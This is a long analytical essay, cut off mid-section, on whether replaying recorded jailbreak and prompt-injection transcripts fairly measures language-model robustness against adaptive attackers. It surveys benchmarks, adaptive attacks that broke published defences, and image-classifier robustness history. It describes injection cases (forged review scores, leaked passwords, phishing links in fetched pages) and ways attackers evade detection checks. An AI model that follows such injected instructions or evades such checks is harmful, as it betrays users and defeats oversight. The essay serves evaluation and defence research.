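# Can replayed attack transcripts fairly measure robustness to adaptive adversaries?

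## What it means to replay an attack

People who test language models for security often replay old attacks. Someone gets a model to misbehave, saves the text that did it, and later sends the same text, unchanged, to a different model to see whether that one misbehaves too. Replay takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and every model gets the same test. It is harder to judge from replay how well a model would withstand a real attacker, who would have changed tactics along the way.

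*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports on 21 staged tasks in which language models attack one another. In one task, the model under attack plays a conference's meta-reviewer, who turns the referees' scores into a decision, and the attacker controls only the authors' rebuttal. The paper's scores are too low for acceptance. After eleven failed attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker ended the rebuttal with an invented section of "corrected" reviews, and Gemini accepted the paper because of the new scores.

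Now suppose an evaluator sends that saved rebuttal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which keeps the original scores and rejects the paper. The evaluator can't tell from this one refusal whether Opus is better at working out who has the right to change a score or whether the attacker simply built the rebuttal for Gemini. The attacker had spent eleven rounds reading Gemini's replies and none reading Opus's. Eleven rounds with Opus might have led it to a quite different text that works on Opus and fails on Gemini.

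Telling these explanations apart requires attacking Opus afresh. Jain and colleagues did this with three attacking models and 20 runs each. Forged scores worked on Gemini in 26 of 60 runs and on Opus in none, so the explanation favorable to Opus looks right for this trick. But in another task, where the model's context contains a previous user's password, Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini in only 3. Attacks saved from Gemini would barely cover this weakness. In the main experiment, the attackers beat Gemini in 53 of 315 runs, and only one of those wins came from the password task. An evaluator who replayed all 53 winning attacks against Opus would learn almost nothing about its tendency to leak the password.

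### Terms

The *target* is the model or system under attack in a test, including any defence around it, such as a filter or an extra paragraph of instructions. The *source model* is the target that the recorded attack was originally developed against (Gemini, for the forged reviews). The *attack transcript* is the saved record of the attacker's inputs in order, usually with the source model's replies. *Reproduction* means that a replayed attack works again on its source model, and *transfer* means that it works on a different target.

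Most of the attacks at issue are jailbreaks or prompt injections. The US standards agency NIST (2025) treats a *jailbreak* as an attack by the model's own user, who wants to get round the restrictions on what the model will produce. A *prompt injection* overrides the instructions that the application's designer gave the model. The user can do this directly. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document that the model will read while working, as with the rebuttal. According to NIST, many such attacks are possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model may follow text as a command when it should count only as data.

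The *judge*, which may be a person, a simple rule, or another language model, decides whether an attack worked. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This can mean the share of individual attempts that succeed or the share of *goals* (say, one harmful request) that the attacker reaches at least once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals, despite the name. The difference is large once the attacker gets several tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 2%, fifty tries give 64%. A rate should therefore be reported with its *attempt budget*, which is how many tries, turns or queries the attacker gets per goal.

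A reported success rate also needs to include the judge's name. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, sent 10,389 scripted attack conversations to a small DeepSeek model. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 26.6% of them succeeded on the first try and 77.9% within ten tries. With the same scripts and target model, but with Meta's safety classification model Llama Guard as judge, the first-try rate was 83.3%.

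A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources it has. Its knowledge ranges from full access to the model's weights to seeing only the model's replies. It might be able to send queries, or to edit documents that the model will read. Chouldechova and colleagues add whether the attacker builds the attack on the target itself or transfers it from another system. This matters a great deal for replay, because an attack replayed on a new target is always transferred. An *adaptive attacker*, by contrast, changes the attack in response to the target's design or replies.

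### Four procedures with one name

"Replay" covers at least four procedures, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest form is *single-prompt replay*, in which the evaluator sends one saved text, either a jailbreak prompt or a document containing an injection, and the judge assesses the single reply. Static prompt-injection tests work this way. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), for instance, includes five families of fixed attack templates on AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools such as email. Every target receives the same text, and there are no later saved turns that might not fit its reply. The test leaves out only the attacker's next move. As *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains, an attacker who reads the response can learn where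 a defence works and where it fails, while a prompt from a fixed set never adjusts.

*List replay* sends a saved series of attempts, each to a fresh session, so the target remembers nothing from one to the next. Jain and colleagues' original attacks also used a fresh session for each attempt. Only the attacker kept notes between rounds, so a saved run is just an ordered list of inputs. They later froze 62 successful lists and sent them to all three models, and the lists worked far more often on their source model than on the others. List replay preserves the wording, the order and the number of tries. Because the target has no memory, no item can clash with something it said earlier. But the attacker wrote the seventh item, for example, after seeing the source model's sixth reply, and a different model's reply might have led it to write something else.

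An attacker can do much worse when it can't learn from its earlier attempts. In a small control experiment on three tasks, Jain and colleagues showed one attacker its earlier attempts and the target's replies, and withheld both from another. With both capped at 15 attempts, the informed attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and the uninformed one in none. A replayed list of attacks falls somewhere between the two, because it reflects how the source model responded but not how the new target does.

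In *attacker-turn replay*, the evaluator takes the attacker's messages from a real conversation and sends them one after another to a new target, which writes its own replies. Those replies stay in the conversation. The scripts in *MultiBreak*, two to six turns long, also belong here, although a language model wrote all the attacker's turns in advance, without a live conversation. Because the attacker's messages are fixed, they may not fit the new target's replies. The third message may build on a draft that this target declined to write, and in the fifth the attacker may thank it for help it never gave. This is *off-policy drift*, the growing mismatch between a recorded conversation and the one the new target would have had. (A "policy" is the rule by which a model chooses its replies, and the recording came from another model's policy.) The drift probably makes cautious models look more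 robust than they are. If a target refuses at the first turn, the rest of the script no longer fits, whereas a live attacker would have noticed the refusal and tried something else.

Because of drift, some evaluators use *full-history replay*. They paste in the whole recorded conversation, including the source model's replies, and have the target write only the last reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken dialogue, does this so that every model answers from an identical context. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) does it with attacks. Its multi-turn prompts contain replies from the small models used to develop the attacks.

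When a replay includes the source model's recorded replies, every target gets the same conversation, but none has the chance to refuse early. Each target starts at the end of a history in which it appears to have already gone along with the attacker several times. This is a fair test of robustness to an attacker who can forge a conversation history, but an odd one if the attacker can't. The source model's quality also affects the score. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary dialogue, reports that a strong assistant's recorded turns can help a model keep track of the user's constraints, while a weaker assistant's turns may help little or reintroduce errors.

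Zhang and colleagues tested one attack method across four models and saw no notable advantage when the target was the model that had written the recorded replies. They take this as a sign that borrowed replies don't bias the test much. That may be right, but the same result would be expected if the recorded compliance made every target more likely to comply. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, found an effect of that kind in conversations about everyday requests, with no attacker involved. They picked pairs of models where one had passed a task and the other had failed it. The failing model's verdict flipped to a pass in 45.8% of cases when it received the passing model's user turns, and in 62.5% when it received the full history. When a model received its own old conversation, the figures were 3.6% and zero. This control can't rule out that some of the flips would have happened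 in any fresh conversation, though the gap is wide.

### The fixed list and the attacker

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn testing, separates static from interactive evaluation by whether the model's reply affects what comes next. In all four kinds of replay, the attacker's next message is the same whatever the target replies. This is true even in attacker-turn replay, where the target's replies become part of the conversation.

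This changes what the test measures. Statisticians distinguish an estimate, the number a study produces, from the *estimand*, the quantity in the world that the number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this distinction to attack success rates and document published comparisons that went wrong because the two rates had different estimands. Success rates from replayed and live attacks also have different estimands.

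Write *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the attacks on a fixed list, and *s*(*M*, *a*) for the probability that attack *a* succeeds against target *M*. Replay estimates the average success rate of the list:

*F*(*M*) = (*s*(*M*, *a*₁) + … + *s*(*M*, *a*ₙ)) / *n*

For a fixed set of goals, a fixed attacker and a budget of *k* attempts, a live test instead estimates *A*(*M*), the expected share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once while reading *M*'s replies as they come. When the evaluator changes the target, the attacks in *A* change but those in *F* do not.

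Static and adaptive attack success rates can be very far apart. MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a re-test in the same setting, using an attack that searches for whatever works, in which the ASR was 96%. But an adaptive rate always depends on the attacker and its budget. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tests MetaSecAlign against six adaptive attacks on two small open models and reports average rates of 12.5% and 5%. The set-ups differ, so these results needn't conflict with the 96%. Jain and colleagues' attackers beat Gemini in 1% of runs on the first attempt and in 16.8% within fifteen attempts, and the overall success curve was still rising when they stopped.

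An attacker who has the list of recorded attacks and the budget to try them all can start by replaying them, and so can expect to reach at least the goals that replay reaches. The attacker may reach many more by adapting, so a replay score of zero is compatible with almost any adaptive success rate.

To rank two models, we only need the model with the lower *F* to also have the lower *A*; the two rates need not be equal. The ranking would still hold if replay understated the danger by about the same amount for every target. The cases of Opus and Gemini suggest that this amount may vary, and that it may depend on where the list came from. The question is whether a fixed list's success rate can stand in for that of an attacker who may adapt, either as an absolute level or, failing that, as a way of comparing systems.

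Researchers have given roughly three answers. Zhang and colleagues want every system to face the same recorded attacks, since otherwise a difference in the attacks, or in the computing power behind them, can be mistaken for a difference between the systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that only an attacker who adapts to the defence can measure its robustness, and that a static benchmark alone is not enough to call a defence robust. The set-up of Jain and colleagues' main experiment suggests a third answer, which is to keep the attacker fixed, with the same models, instructions and budget for every target, and let the transcripts vary.

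## The case for giving every system the same recorded attacks

Suppose two companies each hire a red team, a group paid to attack a system and find its weaknesses. One team reaches 30% of its goals and the other 15%. The second company's model may be more robust, or its attackers may have had less skill or less time. Replaying the same recorded attacks against both models removes differences between the attackers, so any difference in scores has to come from the models, the judge or chance. Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise, because it cancels out differences in how hard the items are.

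Recorded attacks also let other people check the result. If an evaluator publishes the attacks, the exact model versions and the scoring rule, a sceptic can rerun the test and look at the items on which two models differed. Rerunning a live attack produces new attacks each time.

Once the attacks are recorded, testing another model requires little more than generating its replies. The evaluator also doesn't have to release a working attack program. A program that can adapt its attacks to new models is more dangerous to share than a list of texts that worked on old ones. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) built such a program to test jailbreak filters. They concede that others could use it to attack language models automatically, though they note that it invents no new strategies.

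Replay also lets evaluators reuse attacks written by skilled people. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, call manual red teaming the gold standard but say it does not scale. A developer can't recruit hundreds of attackers for every release, but it can save the attacks people have already written and run them again.

### Checking whether old holes have reopened

The case for replay is strongest when nobody wants to generalize from the result. Software engineers keep tests for the bugs they have fixed and rerun them after every change, since a change in one place often breaks something in another. They call this *regression testing*, and it works for attacks too. If Google stops Gemini from accepting forged review scores, it can send the saved rebuttal to every later version and see whether any of them accepts the scores again. The test covers only this rebuttal,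 so it doesn't matter that a real attacker would by now have written something else.

A language model can answer the same text differently from one run to the next, so a single refusal doesn't show that it resists a saved attack. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing five times in a row. A regression test therefore needs many repeats to catch rare failures, and replay makes these easy to run. Even then, a pass shows only that the model resists that wording, because a developer could train the model on the saved texts until they all fail without fixing the underlying weakness.

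### Freezing one step of an agent's run

Recorded attacks must meet a higher standard when they are used to compare different companies' models. Bazinska and colleagues, most of them at the security company Lakera, built the b3 benchmark to make such comparisons. It tests the language models inside *agents*, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its answers, for instance by searching the web or sending email.

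The model stores nothing between calls, so the program must send it everything it needs each time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any searches. An evaluator can therefore save the input to a single call and give it to any model without running the rest of the agent. Bazinska and colleagues combine this saved input with a rule for where the attacker's text goes and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1, and call the result a *threat snapshot*.

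In one snapshot, a travel assistant has just fetched several web pages and is about to plan a seven-day trip to Armenia. The attacker controls the text of one page and wants a phishing link in the plan. The score depends on how much of the link appears in the output. Other snapshots involve a legal assistant with access to protected witness information, a code reviewer reading a poisoned rules file, and a chatbot whose stored memories the attacker has altered so that it will talk only about Winnie the Pooh.

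Each of the ten applications has three levels of protection. The first has few security instructions. The second has a more elaborate system prompt (the application designer's standing instructions) and, where relevant, more harmless material around the attack. The third uses the first level's prompt but has the same model check its own output, and a veto sets the score to zero.

This design avoids conversation drift because the test ends after the target's first output. But as in full-history replay, every model starts from the same state, including models that would never have reached it. A more careful travel assistant, for example, might not have opened the malicious page. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot doesn't measure how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model.

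For attacks that take several turns, the benchmark's paper suggests using a chain of snapshots, each with the earlier replies filled in as a successful attack would have produced them. The lowest score in the chain would then be a lower bound on the overall risk. This looks wrong for a single attempt. If a model gives way half the time at each of three steps, independently, an attacker gets through all three only 12.5% of the time, which is below the supposed lower bound of 50%. The benchmark avoids this problem by testing only single steps.

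### From 194,331 attacks to 210

Bazinska and colleagues collected the attacks through a game. They recruited 947 players and randomly assigned each to one of seven models: Mistral Large, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku. After every attempt, players saw the application's response and a score out of 100. They advanced to the next level by scoring above 75, and competed on a leaderboard. The players were therefore adaptive attackers, and the benchmark preserves the attacks they developed using this feedback.

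The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues sent every successful attack to all seven models, averaged each attack's scores, and kept the seven with the highest averages for each application and level. That left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those the players wrote.

To test a new model, Bazinska and colleagues send it the 21 attacks for each application at all three levels of protection, five times each. The model's *vulnerability score* is the average of the resulting 3,150 scores. It resembles the fixed-list rate *F*, but with partial credit. For example, an attack that extracts half of a secret system prompt earns 0.44. They score the attacks collected in the game with simple rules and text comparisons. They avoided using a language model as judge because players might have attacked the judge instead of the application.

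The researchers tested 34 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, and Haiku 4.5 without it, scored best. Grok 4 scored 0.20, GPT-5 0.28 and Qwen3-32B 0.59, all with reasoning on. Larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th. Models with secret weights mostly beat those with public weights, though part of this gap may come from filters that companies run around their models.

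Turning reasoning on lowered the vulnerability score of most models, but not of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, two of the smallest. Replay is well suited to measuring the effect of a single setting like this. The attacks are the same with the setting on and off, so differences in the attacker's performance can't skew the comparison.

Bazinska and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals around these scores by resampling the five repeats of each attack while keeping the attacks fixed. The intervals therefore cover the randomness in a model's replies, but not how the score might have changed with a different set of 210 attacks.

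Bazinska (2026) explains in Lakera's guide, *How to Run the Backbone Breaker Benchmark (B3)*, that each attack "is replayed against the model". Rerunning the paper's full set of models takes several hours and costs thousands of dollars, which is cheap compared with recruiting the players again. Anyone can download the code and a script for reproducing the paper's experiments from the public collection Inspect Evals (*b3*). But Bazinska and colleagues keep the strongest attacks private, to limit misuse and to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. The public attacks have an average score of 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the 210 private ones. Outsiders can therefore repeat the procedure but can't fully audit the published ranking without the private attacks.

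### Reusing human conversations

To test models against attackers who work over many messages, researchers often use the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set. It comes from a 2024 paper by Li, Han and colleagues, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, in which experienced red teamers attacked four defences, all built on Meta's small Llama 3 8B model. The main test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Up to three people tried each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o confirmed it.

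The red teamers reached between 51.7% and 87.9% of the goals, depending on the defence. On the three defences with public weights, six automated attacks together reached 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%. Li, Han and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two kinds of attack, because people could use several turns and the programs only one. The defences date from 2024, but the conversations are still useful. Most took a person between twelve and eighteen minutes on average to write, and according to the paper, human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

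The published set contains 2,912 prompts in 537 successful conversations. Li, Han and colleagues removed many conversations about biological, chemical and computer security, as well as all of the models' replies. Without these replies, a new target has to write its own, so replaying the set is attacker-turn replay and suffers from drift.

Researchers still use the set two years later. *DeepContext* (2026) includes 35 of its conversations in a test of a filter for attacks that develop over several turns. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, values the set because skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that automated single-turn attacks do not reproduce.

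Song and colleagues sent the multi-turn conversations to five newer models. With Llama Guard as judge, 48.8% succeeded on the first try against Llama 3.1 8B and 40.2% against GPT-4.1 mini. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the figures were 51.2% and 70.1%, which reversed the order of the two models. Identical inputs give every model the same attack, but the judging may still differ between models.

*Conf-Guard* offers some evidence that old human attacks remain useful. It replays conversations from the set, whose prompts people wrote in 2024 for other targets, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash write the replies. It measures how often a harmful reply gets past its filter, and also tests the filter on new attacks that language models wrote turn by turn. With the filter set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, a harmful reply reached the user in 19.8% of the replayed human attacks, compared with 10.1% and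 3.8% of the attacks from the two automated attackers. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the replies in each case and the harmless conversations also differed.

### What a relative comparison needs

Defenders of replay can admit that it understates every attack success rate. Suppose a fixed list of recorded attacks succeeds 5% of the time against one model and 15% against another, while a patient attacker would reach 60% of goals on the first and 90% on the second. Replay greatly understates both rates but puts the models in the right order, which is all that someone choosing between them needs. This defense holds only if replay ranks models in the same order as a patient attacker would.

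**The recorded attacks must favour no target.** Attacks drawn from a single source model are unlikely to meet this condition, as those saved from Gemini showed. Pooling several source models helps, but the pool can still be uneven. On HarmBench, the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks project produced 211 successes against the weakest defence it tested and 124 against the strongest. The red teamers also reported using different methods against different defences. One relied on a game of reversed meanings against CYGNET, a defence with secret weights, but found it almost useless against another defence.

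Bazinska and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning players at random and choosing attacks by their average score across seven models. The ranking did not change when they excluded from each model's score the attacks written against that model. This check can't remove the whole effect, because every attack in the benchmark was chosen for doing well across the same seven models. More reassuringly, those seven scored about the same on average as the models not used in the game, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

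Selecting attacks by their average success rate across models could exclude a weakness peculiar to one model, such as Opus's tendency to leak the password. An attack that always works on one model and never on the other six averages only 0.14, so it would probably not make the list.

Weakness to old attacks plausibly predicts weakness to new ones if robustness is largely a general skill, such as telling instructions apart from data. A model with more of that skill should resist both kinds of attack better. The prediction is much less plausible if a developer has trained a model on published attacks, because the model may then recognize only the old texts. Such a model would rank too high even on a perfectly balanced list of recorded attacks.

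Bazinska and colleagues tested something close to this by having GPT-4.1 rewrite their attacks for ten new applications. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the attacks again for the original applications, the correlation was 0.57. They conclude that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of applications does. They also estimate that about 10% of random rankings would have a correlation of 0.57 or higher. With 34 models, fewer than one in a thousand would, so they seem to have ranked only about seven models in this check.

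The 2024 human attacks give a reason to doubt that replay ranks defences correctly. CYGNET had resisted every comparable automated attack in its developers' own tests, while such attacks succeeded against RR, a related defence, on 8.3% of goals when Li, Han and colleagues tested it. The human red teamers then broke CYGNET on 70.4% of goals and RR on 51.7%. The system prompts may have differed, and several of the automated attacks adapted to their target, so this was not a test of replay. But if the order of two defences can reverse when human attackers replace automated ones, it might also reverse when new attacks replace recorded ones.

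## The case that only an attacker who adapts can measure robustness

Security researchers have a more basic objection to replay than the risk of a wrong ranking. They argue that calling a system robust means claiming that no attack within the threat model will succeed against it, including attacks nobody has written yet. Robustness therefore depends on the worst attack, which may still be unknown.

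Let *T* be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, where one attack can be a whole campaign with many tries and changes of tactics. If *s*(*M*, *g*, *a*) is the probability that attack *a* reaches goal *g* against target *M*, then the worst-case success rate for that goal is

*W*(*M*, *g*) = the maximum of *s*(*M*, *g*, *a*) over all *a* in *T*

A fixed list of attacks is only part of *T*, so its most successful attack gives a lower bound on *W*. The list gives no upper bound, even if every listed attack fails, because an unlisted attack may work.

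A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because testing against it only estimates how common successful attacks are, and an attacker needs just one. Suppose a program generates attacks at random and one in 10,000 works. If an evaluator tests 1,000 of them, there is about a 90% chance that all will fail. An attacker who keeps trying new ones has a 95% chance of at least one success within about 30,000 tries, and one who learns from failures will probably need far fewer.

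This approach comes from computer security and cryptography, where researchers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* applies the same standard to language models. If a cluster of graphics processors can break a defence in 24 hours, the defence isn't secure in the way that good encryption is, which would take more computation to break than anyone has.

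### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had this argument about image classifiers years earlier. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The threat model is unusually clear. In a common version, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The standard attack uses the classifier's *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats many times. Some defences make the gradient useless, which is called *gradient masking*. The attack then gets stuck even though plenty of nearby images would still fool the classifier.

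*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, seven of which relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the threat model in each defence's own paper.

One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers, Xie and colleagues, had tested it against attacks built for a few particular resizings, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead sampled some of the random choices at each step of their attack and followed the average gradient, which reduced accuracy to zero.

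They conclude that every proposed defence needs testing against an *adaptive attack*, which they define as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack must account for the change. An attack recorded before a defence was fully specified can't meet this definition for that defence.

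Two of the nine defences were as robust to adaptive attacks as their papers had claimed. Both used *adversarial training*, which generates new attacks against the classifier while it is learning and trains it to resist them. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Old attacks also helped check new ones. A defence that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy when its developers attacked it directly, but only 67% on images built to fool a different classifier. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one using images made for another classifier, so the direct attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues wrote a better direct attack that reduced accuracy to 30%.

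### Scoring the best attack on each input

Evaluators usually try several attacks and can combine the results in more than one way. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different half.

| | Images 1–50 | Images 51–100 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | fooled | correct | 50% |
| Attack B | correct | fooled | 50% |
| Best attack for each image | fooled | fooled | 0% |

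Suppose every image in a test set has at least one attack that fools the classifier, but the most successful single attack works on only half of the images. An evaluator who reports only that attack will call the classifier 50% robust, even though a real attacker can choose a different attack for each image and fool the classifier every time. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend finding the best attack for each image before averaging over the images.

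*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, gives the same advice. It notes that the two scores are often close in practice, but that scoring each input separately avoids useless comparisons in which one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

Replay evaluators can also use this method by counting a goal as reached if any recorded attack reaches it. This gives a higher lower bound on the attacker's success from the same data. The average scores in the b3 benchmark measure something different, since an attack that always works can have little effect on the average if twenty others never work.

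But taking the best of many attacks can inflate the score, because each added attack gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success. Luck can have the same effect when a target behaves randomly. For some randomized defences, Athalye and colleagues checked that their results held up when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

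### Thirteen defences whose developers had tried

By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence for image classifiers included some kind of adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. The developers had often tested their defence with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting it to their own.

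The *k-Winners-Take-All* defence deliberately masked gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to an image could then make the classifier's error jump, so the gradient at one point was almost useless for predicting the error nearby. The defence's paper claimed 50% accuracy under attack for its strongest version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

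The k-Winners-Take-All paper had also tested its defense with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, and had called this the strongest attack available to someone who can't see inside the target. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, saying that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of 50% robustness or less. This puts a rough limit on what replay can disprove, at least for image classifiers.

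Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and rejecting the image if the classifier's scores for the possible labels shifted too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. They had tried making adversarial examples that could withstand the noise, but these were still detectable because the classifier was abnormally confident about them.

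Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. The detector now caught 17% of attacks, or 10% with a more elaborate version of the attack. When they also accounted for the noise while altering the image, the detector caught none.

A defence could still keep some of its accuracy after attackers got past it. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defence, which used adversarially trained detectors, to survive. Better attacks lowered its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

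They conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Tests with earlier attacks, including adaptive attacks written for other defences, are therefore only a useful sanity check. They advise researchers to focus on new adaptive attacks and move results from older ones to an appendix.

They also say that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and look for its weakest part. Even AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, only partly broke two defences that they broke completely.

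That brings back the problem of unequal red teams. If people have to make the attacks by hand, one defence may look more robust than another only because the expert attacking it gave up sooner.

The reply is that one successful attack disproves a developer's claim that no permitted attack will work, even if it took a long time to find and the attacker tried less hard against other systems. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that there is none. I think this reply works for claims about a single system. It doesn't help someone choose between two systems, because a hole in one is not evidence about the other.

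### Twelve defences for language models

The worst attack is harder to find for language models than for image models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can send a language model any text, so there is no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes in attacks on image models. Gradients are also less useful, because text changes a word at a time rather than by tiny amounts. The strongest attacks often come from people. Yet many researchers went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old prompts.

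Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026). Three defences added or changed instructions in the prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, four used a separate model to detect attacks, and two relied on a test supposedly kept secret from the attacker.

The attacks came from four families, which all follow the same loop: propose an attack, score the result, keep the best candidates, and use them to propose new ones.

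- **Gradient attacks** work out which words to change from the inside of the model. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures. The attacking model also received the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite earlier attempts after reading the target's output, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
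- **Human attackers** took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's reasoning and actions as it responded.

The result is starkest for two prompting defences: *Spotlighting*, which marks off the trusted text with special symbols, and *Prompt Sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious task as something the model had to do before it could help the user, and repeating the user's request does little to counter that.

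These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The table gives the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first with one static template and then with the search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
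| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested any of these defences on that model would have seen a perfect score. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. The static attack worked 0.3% of the time on the undefended model, which made every defence look nearly perfect.

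The table also shows that much of the gap between static and adaptive rates comes from using a stronger attack on the model itself, rather than from getting around a defence. On GPT-5 Mini with no defence, moving from one template to a search with hundreds of tries raised the success rate from 0% to 75%. Most of the defences did little to stop the search.

Information about the defence can still help an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check. With that information, the attacker wrote injections that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

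Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they used different benchmarks and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They aimed to show that the original tests were misleading, and one good attack per defence is enough to show that.

In the contest, the success rate depended heavily on who was attacking. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The 100% figure pools everyone's attempts, and a smaller or less skilled group might have scored lower.

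The worst-case standard also doesn't account for how hard the attacks were to find. Only 0.4% of the contestants' submissions worked against MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reasoning turned on, but the defence still failed by that standard.

An attack proves that a defence can be broken only if it really succeeds, and programs that search for high scores often find false successes. Against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to keep instructions and data apart, the attacking model got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This showed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

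### The same attack with and without knowledge of the defence

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. It tests eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 100 scenarios in which a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction. Half the attacks try to make the agent do direct harm, such as sending money, and half try to steal data.

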